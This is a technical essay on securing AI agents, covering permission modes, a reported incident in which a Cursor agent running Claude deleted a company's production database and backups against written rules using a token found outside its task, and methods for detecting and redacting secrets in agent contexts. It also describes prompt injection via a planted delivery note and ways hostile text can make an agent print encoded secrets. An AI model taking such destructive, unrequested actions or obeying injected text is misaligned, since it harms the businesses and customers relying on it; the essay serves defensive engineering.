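The three Codex configurations in the study do not include its read-only mode. In that mode, as OpenAI defines it, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. A second setting determines when Codex may ask for approval. If it may ask, Codex must request a write and a second party must approve it, as in "Ask for approval". If the user sets approvals to "never", Codex can only read files. OpenAI suggests that combination for automated pipelines, where nobody is present to approve requests.

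OpenAI is also testing a finer system. Its *Permissions* describes named profiles that set which files a command can read or write and which network destinations it can reach. A developer could let the agent read one project, edit one folder in it and contact one domain. This is closer to least privilege than a single read-only switch, but someone has to write the profile and keep it up to date.

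Planning modes can also fail because of bugs. Cursor, another coding agent, has a Plan Mode that its maker markets as read-only until the user approves the plan. In December 2025, after an agent had deleted files and stopped processes against explicit instructions, a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in how the mode enforced its limits. Crane, who had a motive to look for Cursor's failures, reports this in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

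### The deletion at PocketOS

According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, on 24 April 2026. It did so in nine seconds, with a single call to Railway, the company's hosting provider. PocketOS's customers lost reservations and new sign-ups, and some could not find records for people who had come to collect a car.

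In Crane's account, which involves no attacker, the agent was doing routine work in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage that Railway attaches to a service, and found the Railway token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. *AI agent deletes data*, from heise online, quotes Crane as saying that he had created the token only to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes. In *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds*, Raj reports Crane's complaint that Railway did not ask for confirmation or confine the request to staging.

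The company did have written rules, which told the agent not to run destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. The deletion went through Railway's API rather than Git, but the rule was plainly meant to prevent destructive actions the user hadn't requested. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane presents this as a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model composes such an explanation afterwards from the text in its context. The evidence for what the token permitted is stronger, because Railway confirms it.

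Railway disputes part of Crane's criticism that every token was in effect an administrator's and that customers could not narrow one. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies on Railway's behalf that customers could already limit tokens to a workspace, a project or an environment, and that this one had access to the whole account. He concedes that this choice was not obvious when creating a token. Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens he lists restrict where a token works, and only the separate login system for outside applications offers detailed permissions. A token confined to staging should have prevented the deletion. But if PocketOS needed to manage domains in production, a token confined to production might still have been able to delete the volume.

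Crane first restored a three-month-old backup, and Tom's Hardware (2026) later reported that Railway had recovered the deleted data, apparently in full. Railway also changed its API to delay deletions by 48 hours, during which the customer can cancel them, as its website already allowed. A read-only token would have prevented the deletion, whereas the delay makes a deletion recoverable, even when the person or program that made it was authorized to delete.

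Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, and argues that its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That argument is weak because the PocketOS agent had found a token and called the API directly. The server addresses this problem better by using short-lived tokens, storing none of them on the user's disk, and having the user choose which projects the agent can access.

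### Why read-only access does not protect secrets

The agent at PocketOS read a file that gave it the power to delete. Read-only access limits the changes an agent can make with the rights it already has, but a secret grants further rights, and anyone who reads it can use it elsewhere. *Codex CLI Filesystem Security* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how a coding agent can expose secrets. While exploring a project, the agent opens a settings file, a private login key or a file of cloud credentials along with the source code. The file's contents enter the context and can then leave in a tool's output or the model's answer.

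An agent can expose a password it has read even if it has no permission to write. In normal operation, the harness sends the context to the model's provider, and it may also send copies to a monitoring system. Codex can export records of its activity, although OpenAI leaves this off by default. The exported records omit the text of the user's prompts unless the developer asks for it, but the record of each tool result includes a snippet of the output. A password in that snippet would be visible to everyone who can search the monitoring system, probably a larger group than the people meant to have it.

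The checkout agent has the same exposure. The shop may give it a read-only database role, but the password in the log belongs to the checkout service, whose role can write because the service has to record orders. An agent can reveal that password to someone with access to the database even if it can't connect to the database itself.

A developer can forbid reading as well as writing. *Codex Permission Profiles*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes rules in the new profiles that block access to chosen paths, such as all files ending in .env, where programmers often keep passwords. The operating system enforces these rules, so they apply regardless of what the model does. They work well when secrets sit in known files that the agent has no reason to open. The checkout log, however, contains both the password and the evidence for the diagnosis, so the observing part has to remove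 the password and pass on the rest of the text.

Codex's cloud version makes secrets available only during a setup phase, which can use them to download the software a project needs. The platform removes them before the agent starts work, and the agent has no internet access by default. This protects any secret needed only for setup, but an agent that has to query a private service halfway through its task needs another arrangement.

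### Starting with read access only

The usual advice is to start an agent without write access and add rights as tasks require them. This suits agents because nobody knows which permissions a task needs before it arrives. A wrong diagnosis from a read-only agent wastes an engineer's time, while the wrong guess at PocketOS left the company without three months of reservations until Railway recovered the data. Much useful work also requires no write access. The checkout agent can find the connection limit, compare it with the traffic and recommend a new value without changing anything.

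The customers still can't pay until someone raises the limit and restarts the service. If the engineer does this by hand, they will probably use an account with far more rights than the repair needs, and a false number planted in the log could mislead them too. Read-only modes also block work that poses little danger. Gemini CLI's Plan mode rules out 476 of the 552 outcomes available by default. To check whether a fix works, a programmer has to run the tests, which requires approval in Codex's read-only mode.

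Frequent requests for approval can make users less careful. Chen and colleagues, citing Anthropic, note that people accept most permission prompts. Someone who has approved many harmless commands may not read the next one, or may switch to Full Access to stop the prompts. A slightly wider permission that fits the task can therefore be safer than a strict one that the user soon turns off. Codex's default is a compromise of this kind, since it allows edits and commands inside the project folder but blocks network access.

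OpenAI recommends that default for folders under version control and the read-only mode for folders that are not. This makes sense because version control lets a programmer see and reverse what the agent did. An operations team could also sort its own actions by whether they can be reversed. At the shop, the old connection limit is easy to put back, but a restart during a busy hour may interrupt customers mid-payment, which no later configuration change will undo.

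## Finding secrets in what an agent reads

An agent can expose a password with read access alone, so something has to remove the password before the model receives the text. A filter can do this if it covers every route into the context and recognises unlabelled secrets.

### How secrets enter a context

Some secrets are in the context before the agent has read anything. Users paste API keys into a chat so the agent can use a service, and developers leave them in standing instructions, notebooks, tool definitions and MCP server configurations, as Kenney and colleagues describe. A key in a tool definition usually reaches the model at every step.

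Other secrets arrive in tool results, like the connection strings in the checkout log's error messages. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a less obvious route. An agent listed the programs running on a machine, with the full command that had started each one. One command told the program to use a stored Azure key if it could find one, and otherwise a second key written out in full. That key entered the context although the agent had not opened any file of secrets.

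Scripts can also print secrets. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in skills, which are packages that give an agent a new ability. A skill contains a text file of instructions for the model and, usually, scripts, which often run on the user's machine with all the agent's rights. The researchers drew a random sample of 17,022 skills from a February 2026 snapshot of SkillsMP, a marketplace with 170,226 skills.

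They narrowed the sample in three stages:

1. They searched the text and code for credentials that might end up in printed output, files or network requests. This left 3,156 skills.
2. They ran each of these in an isolated container with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and supplied fake credentials with markers that identified the skill. Each skill ran three times on its advertised task and three times with hostile text in the material it processed. Of these, 1,427 behaved suspiciously.
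3. Three reviewers examined those skills by hand. They cleared 907 because the skill had openly declared that it would send the credential and needed to do so.

The remaining 520 skills, 3.1% of the sample, leaked credentials. The reviewers judged 437 of them careless and 83 malicious.

The careless skills had 1,371 faults, of which 1,007 were secrets in printed or logged output. Most of these were left over from debugging, as when a developer forgets to remove a print statement. In an agent, the printed value enters the context instead of appearing on the developer's screen as it would in a conventional program. One skill for Google Workspace printed both its access token and the refresh token used to obtain new ones. Of the other faults, 249 were credentials written into code or documentation, 110 were credentials passed insecurely, for example as command-line arguments, and five were in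 places like shell histories and temporary files.

The paper reports that 466 of the 520 skills leak during normal execution, which is hard to reconcile with its classification. In 237 of the careless skills, a leak appeared in at most one of the three ordinary runs, and the researchers counted them because they leaked when hostile text was present. The other 283 leaked consistently in ordinary use. But the total of 520 may be too low, because the code analysis did not follow a secret from one variable to another. The study also covers only one marketplace and doesn't show how many people use the leaky skills.

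### Why deleting a secret afterwards is unreliable

If the engineer notices the database password in the checkout agent's answer and deletes it from the log, copies may remain in the session history, the monitoring system, the agent's memory and the model provider's systems. A search for the exact password would miss encoded copies, and the engineer cannot search the provider's systems. Xia and Park note that a provider may retain or log prompts even if it doesn't train on them, and that its servers cache prompts to save computation.

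Public code has the same problem. After the skills study, developers removed credentials from their repositories, but the credentials remained in more than 50 forks, which are copies that other people maintain separately.

The dependable remedy for a leaked secret is to replace it, which makes every copy of the old one useless. This takes time, because somebody has to notice the leak and then every service that uses the secret needs the new one. Kenney and colleagues cite earlier research in which many secrets exposed on GitHub were still valid long afterwards. It is better to catch a secret before the harness copies it.

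### How a detector works

A detector can apply several methods in turn, starting with the cheapest and most certain.

The observing part can first search for secrets the system already has. For example, it can look for the shop's database password as an exact string in every log line. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to names. Its filter processes the CV of a person whose name the system already has, so it searches the text for the full name and then for each part of it. Exact matching works even for a weak password that looks like an ordinary word, which the other methods tend to miss. It cannot find a secret that is not on its list of known secrets, such as a key that a customer pasted into a delivery note. It also misses a known secret in a changed form. A connection string may represent the "@" in a password as "%40", for example,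 so the filter should search for common encodings too. The filter needs access to every secret it looks for, which makes it a valuable target.

The next method looks for known formats. Many Amazon access keys begin with "AKIA" and one kind of GitHub token with "ghp_". Scanners match such formats with regular expressions, or regexes, which specify which characters may appear and in what order. Matching is fast, but a small mistake in a regex can make a scanner miss a whole class of secrets. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) generated credentials from scanners' patterns and placed them in different surroundings, such as a configuration file or a function call. Mishra's own scanner found at least 99.76% of them in ten kinds of surroundings, but only 52.33% when the credential ended in a hyphen.

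The cause was a marker at the end of some patterns that requires a boundary between a letter, digit or underscore and some other character. If a credential ends in a hyphen and a quotation mark follows, there is no such boundary. Two patterns then missed the credential, and three matched only part of it, so a redactor that replaced the match would have left the rest in the text. Mishra calculates that the defect never affects one common type of token but affects one in 64 tokens of another type. Gitleaks, a widely used open-source scanner, had a different defect. For six of the nine credential types it detected, it missed a credential if the next character was not on a fixed list.

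Passwords and home-made tokens have no fixed format, so many scanners measure how random a string looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy per character:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the string taken up by its *i*-th distinct character. In the eight-letter word "password", the letter s appears twice and contributes 2/8 × 2 = 0.5 bits. The other six letters appear once and contribute 1/8 × 3 = 0.375 bits each, for a total of 2.75 bits. A string of 20 different characters has an entropy of log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits. Gitleaks uses a threshold of 3.5 bits for secrets with no particular format, so it would discard "password" and keep the 20-character string as a candidate.

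The threshold also excludes good passwords if they are short. The entropy of a string of *n* characters cannot exceed log₂ *n* bits, and log₂ 11 is 3.46, so no password of 11 characters or fewer can reach 3.5 bits. Entropy ignores the order of the characters, so the first 20 letters of the alphabet in sequence score 4.32 bits, the same as a random key made from 20 different characters.

*Rare Not Random*, a post by Gitleaks creator Zachary Rice, proposes a measure called token efficiency, which is the length of a string divided by the number of tokens a language model's tokenizer splits it into. Common words form long tokens, while random strings break into short ones. The password "mcjrx4" has an entropy of only 2.58 bits, but its six characters become four tokens, giving it a token efficiency of 1.5. Rice's filter treats anything below 2.5 as a likely secret. Rice tested token efficiency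 and entropy on candidate strings from CredData, a labelled collection of real and apparent secrets in code. Token efficiency kept 98.6% of the real secrets, compared with 70.4% for entropy. AppSec Santa points out that this is Rice's own benchmark. It measures how well each method sorts strings that have already been extracted. Neither method recognises "password123", which looks too much like ordinary text.

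Surrounding words help with such cases, since a string after "password=" is probably a password. *IssueGuard* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that warns people before they post a secret in a GitHub issue. The tool uses 761 patterns to pick out candidates, and then a small language model classifies each one from the 200 characters around it. Only 6.8% of the strings the patterns select are secrets.

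A detector that depends on context will do worse where there is little of it. Privacy Filter, a small model from OpenAI, labels personal data and secrets in text. OpenAI (2026) reports in the model card that, on short synthetic examples, the model found 70.8% of secrets when a descriptive phrase came before them, 41.6% when the phrase came after, and 36.1% when there was none. A bare password on its own line in a log would be hard to detect.

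Some scanners then test a credential by sending it to the service that issued it. This removes many false alarms in a security audit but works poorly for redaction. It adds a network request, and a failed test doesn't prove that the string is harmless. The checkout database is refusing connections because too many are open, so a test login might fail even with the correct password. A connection string also specifies which server to contact, so a customer who wrote one in a delivery note could make the filter contact a server of their choice.

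Finally, a language model can search for secrets that the rules missed, such as a password that someone describes in a sentence. SlotGuard, a filter that runs between an agent and its model provider, has an optional local model for sensitive text that rules cannot easily describe. The model typically takes 742 milliseconds, while the rules process one of the agent's turns in about 14 microseconds. Xia and Park tested the model on sensitive filenames and found that it greatly improved detection, but its value for finding passwords is less certain.

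### How accurate detectors are

Recall is the share of real secrets that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are real secrets. The following results come from tests on different material, so they are not a ranking.

| Detector | Test material | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruffleHog 3.0 | GitHub issue reports | 55.4% | 93.9% |
| Gitleaks 8.18 | GitHub issue reports | 49.1% | 90.2% |
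| IssueGuard | GitHub issue reports | 92.5% | 92.9% |
| IssueGuard's classifier | 178 GitHub repositories | 51.0% | 86.7% |
| Betterleaks, Rice's successor to Gitleaks | CredData | 91.3% | 87.2% |
| Privacy Filter | CredData, counted by token | 74.7% | 96.5% |

The developers of IssueGuard, Betterleaks and Privacy Filter tested their own tools. Rahman and colleagues built their issue-report benchmark from strings that matched IssueGuard's 761 patterns, so a secret in any other format does not count as a miss. The classifier's precision fell from 92.5% to 51.0% on the repositories, so about half of its alarms there were false.

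Recall can be far lower on unfamiliar material. In *Secrets That Survive Everything*, Gorijala (2026) tested nine scanners on 194 real credentials in the JavaScript that one organisation's web applications sent to browsers. The best scanner that only examined the code as text found 36.6%. The best scanner overall, which Gorijala developed, could also decrypt hidden settings and found 77.8%. All nine missed 27 credentials (13.9%) that a manual review found. An operations log contains different material from this JavaScript, but the results show that recall measured on source code cannot be assumed to hold elsewhere.

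Mishra compared three scanners on the same material and found no statistically significant difference in recall. The test contained hundreds of credentials but only ten types on which all three scanners could be compared. A scanner usually finds either every example of a type or none, so the test had in effect ten observations. Changing how the test material was built raised one scanner's recall by ten percentage points.

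Yashwant and colleagues compared four designs for redacting personal data, which is a different task from finding secrets. They tested the designs on 100 synthetic CVs containing 900 personal details and 600 business terms that the filter was meant to leave alone. The first design used only patterns and the known name. The second used Presidio, Microsoft's tool for detecting personal data, which relies on a language-processing model. The other two were hybrids that used a model to find names and used patterns to find almost everything else.

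The pattern-based design removed 88.9% of the details. It missed all 100 referee names because the system did not have them in advance and names have no fixed format. The other three designs removed every detail, and all four kept every business term. The fastest hybrid took 13.48 milliseconds per CV, or 0.15% of the time a typical model call takes.

The perfect scores are weak evidence because the 100 referees shared five names, and the researchers had adjusted the model-based designs to stop them treating the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person. The timing results are more useful because they suggest that a small local detector need not slow an agent noticeably, although an operations log may be far longer than these CVs, which averaged 523 characters.

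### The chance that one secret gets through

A high recall still leaves a considerable risk when there are many secrets. If a filter catches each secret with probability *r*, and a text contains *n* secrets whose detection is independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − *rⁿ*

With *r* = 0.99 and *n* = 100, the chance of missing at least one secret is about 63%. With a recall of 94%, roughly what TruffleHog achieved on issue reports, the chance is about 46% for ten secrets. To keep it below 1% for 100 secrets, the filter would need a recall of about 99.99%.

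Mishra's results show that detection is often far from independent. If the checkout log repeats one connection string 100 times in the same form, the filter will probably catch every copy or none, so the relevant *n* is closer to 1 than to 100. With 100 different passwords in that form, the chance of any leak is lower than the formula gives, but one failure could expose all of them. The average number of leaked secrets is still *n*(1 − *r*), or one when *r* = 0.99 and *n* = 100.

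The formula also holds only if nobody is trying to defeat the filter. An attacker who can steer an agent with shell access might have it print a password backwards, in pieces or in an encoded form. The Betterleaks scanner can decode text that has been encoded two or three times, according to Help Net Security, but no scanner can cover every transformation. In Xia and Park's tests, simpler versions of SlotGuard left 23.5% of 852 planted credentials recoverable because some were split up or embedded in other text. The full version, which tracks related fragments across a session, leaked none.

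The divided checkout agent is less exposed to this kind of attack because its reasoning part can ask for a service's logs for a given period but cannot choose how the text is encoded. The shop could also estimate *r* for its own logs by planting fake secrets in each format it uses and counting how many reach the model. Any secret type that always gets through needs a new rule, even if the average looks good.

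### The cost of false alarms

A developer can raise recall by redacting anything suspicious, but then the agent loses information it needs. OpenAI says Privacy Filter may mistakenly remove hashes, sample credentials and other random-looking strings, and operations logs are full of these. If every request has a long random identifier and the filter replaces all of them with the same word, the model can no longer match the lines that belong to the same failed payment and might attribute the failure to the wrong service.

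A programmer whose agent keeps failing because the filter removes file hashes it mistakes for secrets may turn the filter off, just as users who tire of approval requests switch to Full Access. A person doing a security audit can dismiss a false alarm, but an automatic filter has usually removed the text before anyone notices.

An attacker could also cause false alarms deliberately. Some patterns for private keys match everything between an opening and a closing marker. A customer who could place both markers in the log might get the filter to delete the lines between them, which could include evidence of fraud.

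A missed production password usually does more harm than a wrongly hidden identifier, so some false alarms are worth accepting. The right balance depends on the data, so Privacy Filter has adjustable settings. Yashwant and colleagues suggest measuring both errors by counting the personal details that leak and the useful terms that survive. The shop could do the same with its logs, where the useful terms are the error codes, connection limits and request identifiers that engineers rely on.

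### Where to place the filter

The developer can put the filter at the data source, in the harness, or at the gateway, which is a server that forwards requests from agents to model providers.

A filter at the source can use the structure of the data. The checkout service can identify which part of a connection string is the password and could leave it out of the log. If the shop can't change the service, the observing part can remove the password before it passes anything on. The password then never reaches the reasoning part or its history. However, each source needs its own filter, and none of these filters covers a key that the engineer pastes into the chat.

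A filter in the harness can apply one set of rules to the user's messages, files, process listings and printed output. Xia and Park prefer to put SlotGuard there, partly because the harness can also restore a hidden value when a tool needs it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues recommend that agent frameworks remove recognised credentials from script output before it enters the context. The filter has to run before the harness writes logs or saves the session, or those records will contain the raw secrets. It doesn't protect agents that use a different harness.

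A gateway can cover all of an organisation's agents, including those whose harness the organisation can't modify. But by the time a request reaches the gateway, the harness may have stored the secret in its history and memory. The gateway also receives one long text, and it may be hard to tell where each part came from. The harness resends the whole context at every step, so the gateway has to scan the same text repeatedly unless it stores earlier results. It offers no protection if an agent can connect to a model provider directly.

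Filters at both the source and the gateway cover more routes than either one alone. But if both use the same patterns, they will miss the same unfamiliar tokens. The gateway filter adds more if it uses a different method, such as a model that uses the surrounding words as context.

### When the detector is itself a model

Redaction is meant to remove secrets before any model reads the text. Taken literally, that rules out using a language model as the detector. If the shop sent its raw logs to an online model to find passwords, it would disclose any passwords in them in the process.

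The shop can limit this exposure by running the detector on its own machines, which OpenAI says is possible with Privacy Filter. The detector should have no tools, network access or memory, and the software that runs it should not log its input. If exact matching and patterns run first, the detector receives only the secrets they missed. The rule is then that no secret reaches a model that can act on it, repeat it or send it elsewhere.

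The form of the detector's output also matters, because a conversational model could repeat a password in its explanation or follow an instruction in the log. Privacy Filter only assigns each token to one of 33 classes, so it cannot write text. SlotGuard's model has to give a line number, the exact words to hide and their type. An ordinary program then accepts the proposal only if those words occur in the text and the type is allowed. A similar program could let a model add redactions but never cancel one made by a fixed rule.

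Hostile text might still cause a detector to miss a secret. OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on sentences that mislabeled personal data, such as one calling an account number a sequence of dice rolls. Privacy Filter's recall was 68.7% across all data types. An attacker could try the same trick by calling a password a product code.

Even a perfect secret detector would not remove prompt injections. The request in the delivery note to switch off the payment check contains no secret, so the filter passes it to the model unchanged.

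## Replacing secrets and restoring them for use

When a filter finds the database password in the checkout log, it has to put something in the password's place. The replacement affects how much of the log the model can still use, and it determines whether a tool can later log in with the real password without the model ever seeing it.

### Three ways to hide one password

The first row of the table shows a connection string as it might appear in the log, and the other rows show three ways to hide its password.

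| Replacement | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| None | `host=orders-db user=checkout password=gull7pier` |
| Generic mark | `host=orders-db user=checkout password=[REDACTED]` |
| Typed placeholder | `host=orders-db user=checkout password=[DB_PASSWORD_1]` |
| Synthetic value | `host=orders-db user=checkout password=k2vqa9txe` |

A generic mark shows only that the filter removed something, while a typed placeholder also gives the kind of value and a number. The harness can keep a private table that pairs each placeholder with its real value. When a tool needs a password, the harness replaces the placeholder with the real password outside the model. Yashwant and colleagues use numbered placeholders like these for names and phone numbers.

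A synthetic value is an invented string in the same format as the real one. *SurrogateShield* (2026) argues for replacing personal data with synthetic values because redaction marks damage the text a model has to interpret, whereas a fake name still reads as a name and a fake Social Security number still passes a format check. Xia and Park extend the argument to credentials. A model that finds "API_KEY" in place of a key may treat the key as missing, or copy the label into a command that then fails to parse.

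People can mistake a synthetic value for a real one. An engineer who copies `k2vqa9txe` from the agent's answer into a configuration file introduces a fault. An engineer is unlikely to make that mistake with a placeholder like `[DB_PASSWORD_1]`, but its label reveals what kind of secret the filter removed.

### When two services hold different passwords

Suppose the checkout is failing for a different reason. The refunds service logs in to the same database under the same user name. Last night someone changed the password and updated the refunds service but forgot the checkout. The agent reads both configurations, and the database log contains rejected logins.

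A generic mark makes both configurations end in `password=[REDACTED]`. The model can't detect that the passwords differ, so it may treat the settings as matching and look for a network fault. Typed placeholders preserve the difference by giving the checkout `[DB_PASSWORD_1]` and the refunds service `[DB_PASSWORD_2]`. The refunds service still works, so its password is probably the current one, and the model can propose copying it to the checkout without receiving either value.

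This works only if the same value always gets the same placeholder and different values get different ones. If the numbering restarted with each file, both passwords would become `[DB_PASSWORD_1]`. If the filter generated a new synthetic value for every occurrence, two identical passwords would look different. The filter also has to undo common encodings before it compares values, or the same password encoded in two ways will look like a mismatch.

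Some products tie the placeholder to a secret's name instead of its value. Daytona runs AI-written code on isolated machines, and its *Secrets* documentation describes placeholders that stay the same when an administrator changes the underlying password. Running programs then get the new password without having to be changed. But the old and new passwords have the same placeholder, so this scheme would hide the checkout's fault as completely as a generic mark would.

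Value-based placeholders still disclose a little information. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection* that these placeholders reveal how many values of each type exist and which are equal. An attacker who can write to the log and see the redacted version could use this to test guesses. For example, if a customer types a guess into a delivery note and it comes out as `[DB_PASSWORD_1]`, the guess was right.

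### Stable identifiers from a keyed hash

A counter and a table are enough to keep placeholders stable within one program. If several filters must produce the same placeholders without sharing a table, they can compute each identifier from the value it replaces, using a hash function. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length and always gives the same string for the same text. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the output of a good hash function.

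An ordinary hash is a poor way to hide a weak password, because an attacker can hash every likely password and look for a match. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) illustrates this with Social Security numbers. Only a billion are possible, so a laptop can hash them all within minutes. An analyst could also build an index of the hashes in advance and then look up any of them immediately. FTC staff later described hashes of such small sets as "trivially reversible through guess and check".

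The password `gull7pier` is two short words with a digit between them. If the words come from a list of 5,000, there are 5,000 × 10 × 5,000 = 250 million such passwords, a quarter of the number of Social Security numbers. A long random API key doesn't have this weakness, but a filter also has to handle secrets that are short or predictable.

The remedy is to mix a secret key into the hash. The standard construction is HMAC, a hash-based message authentication code. SlotGuard, Xia and Park's filter of July 2026, uses it to compute an identifier for a value *v* in session *s*:

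*uₛ*(*v*) = HMAC(*kₛ*, *τ*(*v*) ‖ *v*)

Here *kₛ* is the session's key, *τ*(*v*) is the type of the value, such as "email address", and ‖ joins the two strings. An attacker without the key cannot compute the identifier of a guess, so the list of 250 million candidates is useless. For this reason, *Key takeaways and insights from the EDPB Pseudonymisation Guidelines*, the law firm Stibbe's summary of European data-protection guidelines, rates keyed codes above plain hashes. Including the type gives the same string different identifiers as a host name and as a branch name.

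The key's lifetime determines how long comparisons remain possible. SlotGuard uses a fresh key for each session, which prevents both providers and engineers from matching identifiers across sessions. HashiCorp's Vault, a program that stores secrets, keeps its key longer. *Audit devices* explains that Vault replaces most strings in its audit log with keyed hashes, and that an administrator can have Vault hash a suspected value and then search the log for the result. Anyone who can make that request can also test guesses, so the shop would have to restrict who can make it. Vault also leaves numbers unhashed, which would expose a numeric PIN unless the caller sent it as text.

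### How SlotGuard replaces and restores values

SlotGuard replaces file paths, host names, email addresses and similar details with typed placeholders, whose identifiers come from the formula above. It replaces passwords, keys and tokens with synthetic values. It records each original value and its replacement in a table that lasts for the session, and reuses the same replacement whenever the value appears again.

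For paths, it replaces only the private parts with placeholders. The path `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` becomes `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`. The model can still see that the file is a PDF in a legal folder, but not whose it is or whom it concerns.

For a secret *v*, SlotGuard picks a string at random from all those with the same format:

*zᵥ* ~ Uniform(*F*ₘ₍ᵥ₎)

where *m*(*v*) is the format information it deliberately keeps, such as the length, the prefix and the set of characters, and *F*ₘ₍ᵥ₎ is the set of strings that fit. With ideal random sampling, the substitute reveals nothing about the secret beyond that format. For a long key this gives away almost nothing useful. For a four-digit PIN it tells an observer that only 10,000 values are possible.

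A table of exact values misses a secret that appears in another form, so SlotGuard also keeps a graph of protected values and their substitutes. Links in the graph record when one string contains, derives from or refers to another. If a token appears alone in one tool result and inside a longer string ten rounds later, the link lets SlotGuard treat both as the same secret. The links come from keywords and patterns, so the graph doesn't catch paraphrases, such as a log line that describes a password in words.

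When the model issues a tool call, SlotGuard checks the replacements in it before restoring anything. A path placeholder must be in the session table, have the expected type and resolve to a location within the permitted folders. SlotGuard also checks for characters that would inject an extra command into a shell. It restores a secret only if the synthetic value is in the table and a local tool call needs the secret. It inserts the real value directly into the process, request field or connection string and keeps it out of the transcript. It leaves credential-like strings that aren't in the table unchanged.

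*PromptGraph* (2026) describes a similar rule for a filter on ordinary prompts, which leaves a placeholder unresolved if the model altered or invented it. This is safer than guessing the intended secret, but it can mislead an agent investigating failed logins. If the model miscopies one character of a synthetic password, SlotGuard passes the string on unchanged, the database rejects it, and the failure looks just like the original fault.

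In Xia and Park's tests, SlotGuard correctly restored all 9,229 rewritten paths and rejected all 64 invalid requests they constructed. In a separate set of 24 awkward inputs, it handled 23. The exception was an absolute path to the administrator's private login key, which lay outside the permitted folders.

### What the SlotGuard tests show

In Xia and Park's credential test, SlotGuard leaked none of the 852 credentials planted in 200 synthetic sessions. Typed placeholders and format-preserving substitution without the graph each leaked the 200 credentials planted in split form (23.5%) and hid the other 652. The graph's practical value therefore depends on how often real logs split secrets into pieces, which these sessions can't show.

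The researchers also gave 200 synthetic tasks to four models and measured how many each completed:

| What the model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Kimi-K2.6 | gpt-5.4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 93.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Text with generic redaction | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Text with typed placeholders | 31.5% | 21.5% | 20.5% | 38.5% |
| Text rewritten by SlotGuard | 93.5% | 100% | 98% | 89.5% |

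The methods ranked in the same order on another 160 tasks derived from an office-work benchmark: 0% with generic redaction, 26.9% to 36.9% with typed placeholders and 87.5% to 95.0% with SlotGuard. These tasks replay only the step of choosing the right file. They come from 40 file references, each placed in four folders, so the 160 tasks are not independent.

Typed placeholders should cause a much smaller loss for passwords than for paths. The placeholders in the comparison, modelled on an open-source tool called VibeGuard, also replaced whole paths with a label and a code, which removed the folder and file type that the model needed. Every item in the replayed tasks was a path. A connection string with `[DB_PASSWORD_1]` in it keeps its host, user name and layout, so these results do not show that a password needs a realistic substitute.

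Li and colleagues' experiments support this. Their agent answers questions about de-identified hospital records by writing a query, using examples from earlier queries. A program on the hospital's side replaces private values such as patient numbers with opaque handles before a remote model receives the examples. When the program replaced every field that contained a private value, the agent answered 52.33% of the questions correctly with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 6.17% with MiniMax-M2.5. When it replaced only the private part of each field, the figures rose to 84.17% and 76.83%. The handles were equally opaque in both versions, so the improvement came from preserving the text around them.

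When the researchers turned restoration off in the same experiments, the version that preserved the surrounding text answered only 4.83% of the questions with DeepSeek, because the database needed the real patient numbers.

Both studies address a curious model provider, one that runs the model correctly but may keep and inspect what it receives. Xia and Park used only synthetic or replayed data and didn't test against an attacker who tries to reconstruct secrets from the remaining context. They also state that SlotGuard cannot stop an injected instruction from sending data out, which is the main danger from the delivery note.

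### Planning from a description

A more drastic option is to send the remote model no original text at all. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PLANTWIN*, have a local program build an abstract description of the files, logs and settings, and a remote model plans from that. The program works in four stages:

1. It classifies each item, for example as a log, a configuration or a container of secrets, and notes what the agent can use it for.
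2. It removes names, addresses, paths, keys and other identifiers.
3. It replaces exact values with broad ones. A count becomes "one", "few" or "many", and a date becomes "today", "recent" or "stale".
4. It writes the result in a fixed format with no free text, and links related items with labels such as "depends on" or "conflicts with".

The remote model might receive a description of `artifact_17` as a recent configuration, classed as restricted, that conflicts with `artifact_18`. It can then request operations from a fixed list, such as comparing the two. A local gatekeeper checks each request, runs it on the real data and puts the result through stages 2 to 4 before returning it.

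This could work well for the checkout with the wrong password, because a local program can compare the two passwords and report a conflict without giving either one a placeholder. It works less well for the original fault, where the model has to know that the service allows, say, 50 connections and needs 80. Both numbers would become "many", so a local tool would have to calculate the new limit.

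Yu and colleagues tested PlanTwin on 60 synthetic tasks with four remote models. PlanTwin kept all the sensitive items from the models, whereas ordinary pattern-based redaction let 16.5% through. They scored each plan from 0 to 1 by how well its operations matched the expected ones. With Kimi K2.5, plans scored 0.808 using PlanTwin, 0.843 using the full original text and 0.887 using ordinary redaction. The best model running entirely on the local machine scored 0.567. A plan with a high score can still fail when the local tools carry it out.

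A description can identify a file even if it contains no names. In a simulated attack, an adversary saw one description and had to pick the matching file from 15 candidates. Random guessing succeeded 6.6% of the time. Knowing the kind of file raised this to 33.5%, and knowing every field raised it to 94.1%.

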